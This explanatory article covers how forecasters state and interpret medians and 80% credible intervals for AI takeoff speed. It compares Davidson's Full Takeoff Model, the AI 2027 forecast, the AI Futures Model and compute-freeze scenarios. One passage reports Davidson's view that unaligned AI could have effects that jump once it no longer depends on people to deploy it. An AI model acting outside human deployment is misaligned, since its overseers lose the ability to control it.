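# Reporting median estimates and credible intervals for AI takeoff speed

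## What a takeoff-speed estimate says

A takeoff-speed estimate is a forecast of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Forecasters usually give it as a middle value with a range around it. In July 2026, for example, a forecaster asked what would happen if an AI company lost 90% of its R&D compute (the computing power it uses for experiments, running automated researchers and training its best models). The answer was "about 6x slower in the median case", and the range around that figure, which the forecaster labelled "80% CI", ran from 3.5x to 8x.

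"6x slower" is a ratio of two lengths of time. If the company would need one year to get from a lower level of AI capability to a higher one with the compute it has, it would need about six years with a tenth of that compute. In both cases the forecaster holds compute fixed from the moment the company reaches the lower level, so neither figure describes a company that keeps buying chips.

The estimate is given "in the median case" because nobody knows the right values for several of the model's inputs. The forecaster ran the model many times with different plausible values, and half of the runs gave a slowdown above roughly 6x. The "80% CI" is the range to which the forecaster gives an 80% probability, here 3.5x to 8x. By the usual convention, the other 20% splits evenly, with 10% below 3.5x and 10% above 8x. For the one-year climb, the forecaster therefore gives a 20% chance that the true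 answer is shorter than three and a half years or longer than eight.

### Takeoff and the loop behind it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research, or part of cognitive work in general, to far surpassing humans. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the classic definition as the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) to superintelligence, but says both terms are vague. Forecasters therefore choose their own start and end points.

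Takeoff speed differs from timelines, which *Quickly, There's No Time* defines as how long it will take to reach the big milestones at all. Two people can agree that AI will write all of an AI company's code by 2030 and still differ tenfold on how long superintelligence will take after that. Cotra suspects that much of today's disagreement about AI risk is about takeoff speed. She thinks many of the people who worry little expect AGI soon but believe it will take a long time to transform the real world.

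The case for a short takeoff starts from a feedback loop. AI companies make progress by using more compute and by improving their software. Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Software progress covers everything else that makes AI better. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), include algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the tools wrapped around a model and techniques that let it reason for longer before it answers. People have done most of this software work so far. Once AI can do it, better AI amounts to more research labour, which produces better software and therefore even better AI to use in research.

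Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes three scenarios. In the first, past progress doesn't speed up future progress, so the field moves at a constant rate. In the second, a slow takeoff, early coding assistants speed research up a little and later systems speed it up many times over, so the late stages take much less time than the early ones would suggest. In the third, takeoff is sudden and fast.

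The loop may not keep accelerating progress. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes compute, which adding AI researchers doesn't provide. If AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh these limits, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. If it doesn't, research speeds up suddenly when AI takes over, then slows down again. Much of the width of published intervals comes from uncertainty about which would happen.

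Modellers usually measure AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If better software lets one FLOP do what ten did five years ago, a training run of the same physical size has ten times the effective compute. This lets modellers combine gains from better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms on one scale. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, so three years at that pace would multiply it by about a thousand.

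Given a scale for measuring AI capability, takeoff time is roughly the distance to cover divided by the speed of progress. Tom Davidson reasoned this way in the Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023. In his simplest calculation, the distance is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, or four orders of magnitude. Human effort alone covers half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff takes eight years. If AI does part of the research, progress speeds up along the way and takeoff takes less time. This reasoning assumes that more effective compute means more intelligence, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

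### Median, percentile and interval on ten runs

Suppose a forecaster runs a takeoff model ten times, draws the uncertain inputs afresh each time, and sorts the resulting durations in years:

0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4, 3.5, 5, 9, 30

The median is the value with half the runs below it and half above. With ten runs, it falls midway between the fifth and the sixth, at 2.1 years. The mean of the same runs is 5.5 years, longer than eight of the ten, because the 30-year run raises it. If that run had been 300 years, the mean would be over 32 years and the median would still be 2.1. This is the main reason forecasters in this field report medians.

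The 10th percentile is the value with a tenth of the runs below it, the median is the 50th percentile, and the 90th is the value with a tenth of the runs above it. An 80% interval normally spans the 10th to the 90th percentile. A quick way to get one from these ten runs is to drop the shortest and the longest, which leaves 0.6 to 9 years. Ten runs are too few for this to be exact. A common rule in statistical software interpolates between neighbouring runs and puts the upper end at 11.1 years. With thousands of runs, the rules agree closely.

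The range is lopsided, reaching a year and a half below the median and almost seven years above it. This is typical of durations, which can't fall below zero but can be very long. The range also doesn't show how far out the excluded runs lie, because it covers only the middle eight. It would be the same whether the longest run lasted 30 years or 300.

The forecaster can also use the sorted list to estimate the chance that takeoff finishes within any chosen time, which the median and interval don't show. Three of the ten runs finish within a year, so the forecaster would put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at 30%. Six finish within three years, so the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years would be 60%.

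### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

"CI" can stand for two different things, and forecasters seldom spell out which they mean.

A credible interval expresses a degree of belief. Someone who states an 80% credible interval of 3.5x to 8x thinks, given everything they know, that there is an 80% chance the true value is in that range, and should be willing to risk $4 to win $1 betting that it is.

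The percentage in a confidence interval describes the sampling procedure that produced it. Suppose a researcher times fifty randomly chosen programmers on a task and uses the results to compute an 80% confidence interval for the average time of all programmers. The 80% means that if many researchers repeated the exercise with fresh samples, about 80% of their intervals would contain the true average. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true average.

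AI takeoff has never happened, so there is no sample from which to estimate its length or speed, and any interval for either has to be a credible interval, whatever its label. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) write "median + 80% CI" above numbers they reached mostly by argument. For example, they estimate how long human researchers without AI help would need to get from an AI that matches the best coder to one that matches the best AI researcher. They give a 15% chance that the gap is zero. Otherwise, their median is four years, with an 80% CI of 1.5 to 10 years. They reached those endpoints by giving a weight and a range to each of several ways the gap might turn out, then approximating the mixture with a single curve, rather than by using a data set. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

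A confidence interval tends to narrow as the sample grows, but running a simulation a million times instead of a thousand doesn't justify a narrower credible interval, because the runs are not observations of the world. Extra runs estimate the 10th and 90th percentiles implied by the forecaster's assumptions more precisely, but leave the distance between them about the same. To justify a narrower interval, the forecaster has to learn more about the inputs.

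The spread of a model's runs is the forecaster's own credible interval only if the forecaster believes the model, and most forecasters believe it only partly. Davidson adjusted his simulated durations by eye because the model left out some kinds of sudden progress and various delays in training and deploying AI. His personal 90th percentile for the general economy was 20 years, compared with 12.5 in the simulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) likewise separates the model's output from its forecasters' "all-things-considered" views, which allow for what the model omits. The forecaster behind the July 2026 headline thought that a real tenfold cut would, if anything, slow progress somewhat more than the model implied.

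### The four forms of headline

The simplest takeoff-speed estimate is a duration, the calendar time between two capability milestones. Davidson's runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Some forecasters give dates for the milestones, from which readers can calculate the duration. Others give probabilities for round thresholds. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson restates his durations as the chances of a takeoff shorter than one, three and ten years. A related kind of estimate is the length of a delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the compute that companies devote to making AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

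A speed factor is the number of times faster progress runs than in some baseline period. Kokotajlo and Lifland define theirs in working weeks, so the factor is 5 if one week of research with AI help yields as much software improvement as five weeks without it. Cotra proposes a version for physical technology that counts how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into a calendar year. A speed factor is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says what kind of progress it counts and what the baseline is.

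A speed-up factor also describes only one moment, and it can change as research proceeds. Research that would take humans ten years takes two years at a constant factor of 5. If the factor instead rises from 5 to 25 during the research, growing by the same percentage with each unit of work done, the research takes almost exactly one year. An estimate based on the starting factor would be about double the true duration, and one based on the final factor would be less than half of it.

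The July 2026 headline is a slowdown factor, which compares how long the same stretch of capability takes with and without an intervention, in this case a compute cut. A ratio is attractive because a forecaster can have a fairly firm view of it while having very little idea how long takeoff would last. The top of the 3.5x to 8x range is a bit over twice the bottom, whereas the 90th percentile of Davidson's simulated durations is more than fifteen times the 10th. But somebody deciding whether to cut compute probably cares about time gained, which is (*N* − 1) × *D* for a slowdown factor *N* and a default duration *D*. At 6x, a takeoff that would have lasted three months gains fifteen months, and one that would have lasted three years gains fifteen years. The estimate of time gained therefore includes all the uncertainty about *D*, which the narrow interval around 6x does not reduce.

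The remaining form is the probability that some number of years of progress fits into a much shorter time. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The forecaster fixes a window of time and estimates how much progress AI makes in it, measured in years at the recent pace, without setting an end milestone. The fixed window makes this form easy to confuse with a threshold probability for a duration, but a 60% chance of three years' progress in a year is a much weaker claim than a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence in a year.

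An estimate in this form also gives percentiles of the speed factor. Three years of progress in one year is an average speed factor of 3, so the two probabilities put the median of that average between 3 and 10, and its 80th percentile near 10. These factors are for overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant and attribute half of recent gains to software, so software progress has to speed up by twice each factor to produce it.

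### The models

Five pieces of modelling, all from a small circle of forecasters, illustrate these forms.

| Model | Author | Date | Form of headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 2023 | Duration, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Duration, from an AI that matches the best human coder to superintelligence, with projected dates |
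| Software intelligence explosion model | Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | August 2025 | Probability that X years of progress fit into Y months |
| AI Futures Model | AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Duration, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, often as the chance of a takeoff under one or three years |
| Compute-cut estimate | A forecaster using a modified AI Futures Model | July 2026 | Slowdown factor for a tenfold compute cut |

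The estimates in the table are not independent. Davidson worked on two of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland built the AI Futures Model with colleagues to replace their AI 2027 forecast. The compute-cut estimate uses the AI Futures Model's parameter ranges but changes how effective compute accumulates. Agreement between two of the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

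A median from the AI Futures Model is also hard to interpret unless the month is given, because the model can change while keeping its name. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of estimating how far off full coding automation is, one based on how much AI already speeds up software engineers and the other on AI revenue. The project published another update in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on how much AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic.

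## Defining the quantity: milestones, baseline and conditions

Davidson's 2023 simulation gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, measured from 20% to 100% automation of the cognitive tasks in the world economy. For the tasks in software and hardware R&D for AI alone, the same simulated futures gave a median of 4.3 years and an interval of 1.6 to 14.6 years. Open Philanthropy published both results in one table.

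Before making an estimate, a forecaster has to decide which milestones mark the start and end of takeoff, what baseline "faster" and "slower" refer to, and what happens to compute between the milestones. The forecaster also has to decide what conditions the estimate assumes and over what period to average a speed that keeps changing.

### Start and end milestones

Davidson's milestones refer to the tasks AI could "readily" automate. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use AI for it, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. To readily automate the task, they must also be able to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving might be enough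 to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives his personal probabilities for both sets of tasks. For the whole economy, he puts about 25% on a takeoff of under one year, 50% on under three years and 80% on under ten. For AI R&D, the figures are about 10%, 30% and 70%. He warns that none of these numbers is robust.

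The R&D takeoff is slower because Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could automate 20% of the economy, it might already have automated 40% of AI research and made that research about 1.8 times faster. Measuring takeoff from 20% of the economy therefore excludes the slow early period when AI was only beginning to help with research. In the simulation, the median date for automating 20% of R&D comes about a year and a half before the median date for 20% of the economy, but the two median dates for full automation are less than half a year apart.

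Subtracting one of those median dates from the other doesn't give the median duration. The median date is early 2038 for 20% automation of the economy and early 2043 for full automation, a gap of five years, but the median duration is 2.9 years. One reason is that the run with the median start date generally isn't the run with the median end date. Another is that the dates include runs in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100, while the durations exclude them.

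Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* defines several other clocks. One measures "cognitive output", the number of remote human workers it would take to match what people and AI produce together. It runs from the point where AI doubles this output to the point where AI multiplies it by ten. Another runs from 5% annual growth in world GDP, well above the recent 3%, to 20%. The simulation gives these results in years:

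| Clock | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in AI R&D | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| AI multiplies cognitive output by 2, then by 10 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| World GDP growth of 5%, then 20% | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The longest median is twice the shortest. The median in the GDP row is probably too short, because Davidson's simulation leaves out delays from regulation and slow adoption. He separates capabilities takeoff (how fast AI improves) from impact takeoff (how fast its effects on the world grow). If AI is aligned (does what people intend), he tentatively expects about ten years between AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks and AI doing more than 95% of them. His figure for AI that *could* do the tasks is about three years. If AI isn't aligned, he expects impact takeoff to be faster than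 capabilities takeoff, because AI's effects could jump once AI systems no longer depend on people to deploy them.

Changing the end milestone also changes the estimate. Davidson's best guess for takeoff on the classic definition, from AGI to superintelligence, is less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. He could therefore have chosen "under a year", "three years" or "ten years" as his headline estimate without changing his views.

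Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure that needs no start or end point. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The quantity to forecast is then the ratio between one doubling time and the next. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and he expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during takeoff. The ratios were between 2 and 3 for the four doublings up to 1913 and have stayed below 2 since. Davidson finds this measure less arbitrary than a duration but harder to think about. AI may also have a dangerous capability long before it affects economic output. Davidson relies mainly on the task-based measures, although the share of tasks that AI could automate is hard to measure.

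### Faster or slower than what

The obvious baseline for a speed factor is the recent past. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* says the natural way to estimate progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research is to compare the speed of algorithmic research that year with its speed in earlier years, when people did the work.

A baseline set in the recent past changes as AI tools improve. If these tools already make research 1.5 times faster than unaided people would, a future factor of 6 over unaided people is only a factor of 4 over today's pace. A forecaster who writes "6x faster than now" and one who writes "4x faster than now" may have the same future in mind, if the first is comparing with unaided people. Davidson avoids this problem in his measure of cognitive output by comparing with a world that has no AI developed after 2020. That baseline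 is fixed, but it becomes harder to observe each year as fewer people work without newer AI.

The baseline for a slowdown factor or a delay is a forecast of the path AI would take without the intervention. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay gains in AI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete. Its baseline draws on OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and on OpenAI's own projections. If those projections are too high, the slowdown removes less compute than the paper assumes, and the true delay is shorter.

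### What happens to compute

The simplest choice is to hold compute fixed, as Davidson and Houlden did. They split recent progress evenly between software and compute, so compute growth at its recent pace would add roughly half a year of progress to each calendar year. Three years of progress in one year would become three and a half. The AI 2027 forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland also assumes no increase in training compute. Its median of about one year from superhuman coder (SC, an AI that matches a company's best programmer while being much faster and cheaper) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) depends on that assumption.

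Forecasters can also set the path of compute growth in advance. The AI Futures Model does this, so compute keeps rising but AI doesn't speed up chip design or manufacture. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland reports that the model, run with his own parameters, gave a 43% chance of getting from an Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a project's whole coding staff, to ASI in under three years. He raised this to 60% in his all-things-considered view. One of his main reasons was that AI would probably speed up hardware research, chip production and the wider economy within that time.

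In Davidson's simulation, compute responds to AI. Investors spend more once AI's economic value becomes obvious, and AI helps design better chips. Many of his takeoffs of under a year depend on this response, because they happen when the gap between 20% and 100% automation is small and companies cross it quickly by devoting a fast-growing share of the world's chips to the largest training run. A forecaster who kept his other inputs but held compute fixed would lose many of those fast takeoffs.

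### Freezing compute growth in 2027 or in 2029

In a forum comment, one of the AI Futures Model's developers posted runs that show how much the date of an intervention matters. The developer used Kokotajlo's parameter values and stopped all growth in the compute used for experiments and training, from the start of 2027 in one case and from the start of 2029 in the other.

| | No freeze | Freeze from 2027 | Freeze from 2029 |
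|---|---|---|---|
| AC arrives | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Slowdown from freeze to AC | – | about 4x | under 2x |
| Time from AC to ASI | 1.33 years | well over 5 years | 4 years |
| Slowdown from AC to ASI | – | about 4x or more | about 3x |

Delaying the same policy by two years cuts the slowdown to AC by more than half. The difference is larger in calendar time, since the earlier freeze delays AC by nine years and the later one by one year. The slowdown also depends on which milestones are used. With the 2029 freeze, the time from the freeze to AC rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years, a factor of 1.8. The factor is 3 from AC to ASI and about 2.5 from the freeze to ASI. Someone could report any of these as "the slowdown from freezing compute in 2029". Each column is a single run with one set of parameters, so none of these factors has an interval.

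The developer's reconstruction of the 4x by hand shows why a freeze on compute takes time to work. Experiment compute currently grows about 3x a year and the human workforce about 2x, and the developer expects these rates to fall to about 2x and 1.5x by 2030. Multiplying experiment compute by 10 multiplies research effort by only about 2.5, and multiplying labour by 100 multiplies it by perhaps 3. Growth in compute therefore multiplies research effort by about 1.3 to 1.55 each year, and growth in labour by only 1.1 to 1.2. Compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, so a freeze leaves about 30% of that growth.

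Software progress slows gradually after the freeze, because the company keeps the compute it already has. Improvements keep getting harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain the same rate of progress. With less growth in effort, software progress falls towards 30% of its default rate. The developer roughly estimates that it averages about half the default rate over the first twelve years. If software and growth in training compute each supply half of AI progress by default, overall progress in those years averages about a quarter of the default speed, because the freeze removes compute's contribution and halves software's.

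This calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research. More AI labour makes the company less dependent on compute growth, but plentiful coding labour also makes experiment compute a tighter bottleneck. The developer guessed that these effects roughly cancel in the 2027 case.

The slowdown depends heavily on the averaging period. Right after the freeze, progress from training compute has stopped but software still advances at full speed, so the slowdown is 2x. Many years later, with software advancing at 30% of its default rate, the slowdown approaches 6.7x. The 4x figure is an average over about twelve years. The 2029 freeze increases the time to reach AC by less than 2x, largely because AC is so close that the company reaches it before the missing compute has much effect.

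Unlike a freeze, a cut in the level of compute imposes the full loss on the first day. A tenfold cut immediately puts a company tenfold behind its default path. A freeze takes about two years to put it that far behind if its compute would have tripled every year, and a little over three years if it would have doubled every year.

The baselines also differ. The baseline for the July 2026 estimate of about 6x for a tenfold cut already includes a freeze, whereas the baseline for the 4x estimate is a company whose compute keeps growing. A policymaker who compared the two numbers would learn little about whether a cut works better than a freeze. To find out, the forecaster would have to measure both against continued growth.

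### What the forecast takes for granted

Almost all takeoff estimates are conditional. Davidson's durations, for example, cover only the simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100, which were 89% of the total. Takeoff lasted less than 2.9 years in half of those, so the simulated probability that takeoff both finishes by 2100 and takes less than 2.9 years is about 45%.

An estimate can also be conditional on AI capabilities improving continuously, without sudden jumps. Davidson gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, but about 15% under this condition. Both estimates use the same milestones, and quoting the 15% without its condition would make him sound more confident of a slow takeoff than he is.

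It is easy to overlook whether a forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown. Davidson guesses that it would take less than a year to get from AGI to superintelligence if humanity doesn't choose to go slower, which he thinks it should. But for going from 20% to 100% automation, he lists a deliberate slowdown among the reasons takeoff might last more than five years. Adding the two durations would mix a forecast that allows for a slowdown with one that excludes it.

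Some forecasts also fix the start date. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027. Their result applies to takeoff from that date, and a later start could give a different result because companies would have more compute by then.

### A checklist, applied to two headlines

Davidson's takeoff probabilities for the economy and Lifland's for the AI Futures Model look like estimates of the same quantity. Davidson gives about 25% to a takeoff of under one year and 50% to under three years, while Lifland gives 30% and 60%. The left-hand column below lists what a headline must include.

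| What to state | Davidson, 2023 | Lifland, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start milestone | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI can replace an AI project's whole coding staff |
| End milestone | AI could readily automate 100% of those tasks | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Capability or real-world effect | Capability | Capability |
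| Baseline for "faster" or "slower" | None needed for a duration | None needed for a duration |
| Compute | Grows, and AI speeds up the growth | Grows along a set path in the model; Lifland allows for AI's effect on hardware by judgment |
| Conditions | AGI arrives by 2100 | AC arrives first; Lifland's median date for it is mid-2032 |
| Averaging period | The whole stretch between milestones | The whole stretch between milestones |
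| Model output or adjusted view | Adjusted | Adjusted, from 26% and 43% |

Lifland seems to expect a slightly faster takeoff than Davidson, but their forecasts cover different ranges of AI capability. Davidson's ends when AI can do what human professionals do, while Lifland's continues until AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. To reach a comparable end point, Davidson's forecast would also have to include the time from AGI to superintelligence, which he expects to be less than a year.

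The start points are harder to reconcile, because replacing a company's programmers doesn't correspond to any particular share of the world's cognitive tasks. If an Automated Coder arrives well after AI could automate 20% of the economy, part of Davidson's takeoff is already over when Lifland's begins, and Davidson might expect faster progress than Lifland from there. If it arrives before that point, Lifland's forecast is faster than Davidson's by a wider margin than the headline figures show.

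One milestone in the AI Futures Model, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is close to Davidson's end point. Comparing the time to that milestone with Davidson's durations would remove most of the mismatch between the end points. Matching the start points would still require estimating what share of economic tasks AI could automate when it replaced the programmers.

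## Choosing ranges for the uncertain parameters

After defining the quantity, a forecaster has to give each uncertain input a range and say how probability spreads across it. Ranges come from measured data, small polls of researchers, analogy and guesswork, often in combination. In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden used all four. They start their model when AI fully automates AI research, replacing every researcher with 30 equally able copies that each think 30 times as fast. Three inputs drive their results:

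| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Small polls and rough calculations |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Measured data, adjusted by judgment |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude of efficiency | 6 | 11 | 16 | Analogy with the human brain, and guesswork |

A fourth, less important input covers how much research gains from more people working in parallel.

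### Measured data: the yearly rate of software progress

A parameter's range can be very wide even when there is measured data on it. Most takeoff models use the current rate of software improvement as an input, because AI would multiply that rate. The rate also affects how much a compute cut slows AI down. Researchers usually measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute required for a given level of capability. At 3x a year, reaching the same capability requires a third as much compute as it did a year earlier.

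The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives about 3x, but from the cost of running models. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5x to 10x a year for frontier models, but the estimate drops to 3x when it is limited to openly available models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these figures alongside a 2025 guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

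Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that never took the same tests. Its main method gives 6x a year, and two alternatives give 10x and 20x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates 16x to about 60x a year for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a dozen or so capability levels, the analysis fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The low estimate is the median slope of these lines, and the high estimate is a weighted average.

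In MIRI's full results, the slopes behind those two numbers range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. A critic thought this spread suggested that the method is unreliable, and suspected that the result depended heavily on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Removing both lowered the average to 44x but left the median at 16x, so the suspicion was mostly wrong. The critic also noted that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models do more of their reasoning after training, so the training figure leaves out some of the compute they use.

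Much of the gap between 3x and 60x comes from measuring different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute that later developers need to reach an existing capability falls. These developers can train small models on the outputs of large ones, and they already know the goal is achievable. A takeoff model needs the rate of progress at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to copy. Catch-up may therefore be faster, though poor returns to extra compute at the frontier could have the opposite effect.

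The newest estimate is a judgment that draws on all of these. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho put the yearly rate at about 10x, with an 80% credible interval of 2x to 50x. He added that his numbers might change from one day to the next. None of the later work listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which runs to September 2026, is presented as a new estimate of the yearly rate.

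| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, on updated data) |
| *The Price of Progress*, November 2025 | Cost of running open models | about 3x | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Catch-up, including post-training | 16x to 60x; overall view 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
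| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, by judgment | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Small differences in a yearly rate compound. Over five years, 3x a year multiplies efficiency by 243, 10x by 100,000 and 60x by almost 800 million. A forecaster who chose a narrow range around 3x because several sources agree on it would ignore most of the disagreement between estimates. The 2x to 50x interval is the most defensible starting point, since it covers post-training (the fine-tuning and other work that follows pre-training) and allows for flaws in all the methods.

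Even a perfect measurement of past software progress could mislead a forecaster who holds compute fixed. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, finds that most pre-training gains come from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to a modern transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 on a very small run and 26 on a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds at today's scale, some past "software progress" was a by-product of growing compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. But the largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the paper extrapolates.

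### Adjusted data: the returns to research

For r, Davidson and Houlden start from a measurement in a neighbouring field. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Five adjustments turn this into an estimate for fully automated AI research:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
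| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also yields more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and other post-training gains | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | No bigger machines for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Researchers use up easy improvements before AI takes over | 1.2 |

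Some of these steps are based on data. The first factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times for image-recognition efficiency. The other steps are based mostly on judgment. The final figure is close to the original 1.4 only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel.

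Davidson and Houlden set the range at 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. If each of the five adjustments were typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others, the combined error would typically be a factor of about 2.5, and more than one estimate in five would be off by more than a factor of three. The range is therefore reasonable for an 80% interval, but too narrow to contain every plausible value.

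The median matters here because progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The chosen range gives that a 58% probability, which is the source of the "~60%" chance of acceleration in Davidson and Houlden's summary. Leaving out the last adjustment, but keeping the factor of three either side of the median, would raise the probability to 74%.

The disagreement over the yearly rate also affects r, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Epoch AI points out that other estimates of r use the old 3x figure. Replacing it with 10x would roughly double r. Ho nevertheless came to think a self-sustaining acceleration was less likely, because the same estimates credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs.

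### Small polls: the initial speed-up

Nobody can measure how fast research would go with a workforce that doesn't exist yet, so Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them about the scenario of 30 copies at 30 times the speed. Their estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.5x (three years of progress in two years) to 20x (sixty years of progress in three years), though the published summary gives a range of 2x to 20x.

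The geometric mean of the five answers, which is the fifth root of their product, is about 5x. It suits ratios because it treats "twice as fast" and "half as fast" as errors of equal size. With only five respondents, a single answer can change the mean a lot. If we use each person's answer for the shortest period they considered, dropping the highest answer lowers the mean to 3.5x and dropping the lowest raises it to 6.7x. The answers also depend on the period. One researcher expected 10x over the next three years' worth of progress but only about 3x over ten years' worth, while another expected 3x over a shorter period and 5x to 10x over a longer one.

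The interviewers also asked about four separate sources of speed-up: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. Multiplying each person's figures for these gives estimates with a geometric mean of 14x, nearly three times the direct answer. The person who answered 20x directly gave figures that multiply to between 400x and 20,000x, while one who answered 3x gave figures that multiply to about 1.5x. Multiplying can count the same gain twice, since a team that skips a pointless experiment gains nothing from removing its bugs. Most of the figures also apply only to the experimental part of a project. The direct answers therefore deserve more weight, though Forethought warns that it found the interviewees through its own professional networks and that they probably lean towards expecting fast progress.

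Davidson and Houlden double both means to convert them from overall AI progress to software progress, which gives 10x and 28x. They also have three other numerical estimates:

- **5x**, from the AI 2027 forecast's list of the ways a superhuman coder would save time. That AI may be slightly less capable than the one in their scenario.
- **15x**, from a formula in which the rate of progress rises with the square root of research labour, with a further discount for people working in parallel.
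- **21x**, from asking how much researchers would slow down with less compute.

The last of these shows how much judgment can go into a poll. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because people at frontier companies probably depend more on compute. They then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtyfold cut, so workers who think 30 times as fast would make progress about 7 times as fast. Multiplying by 3 for the extra copies gives 21x. If they had kept the 60% and assumed the same proportional loss for every tenfold cut, they would have got about 14x instead of 7x, and the final figure would have been twice as high.

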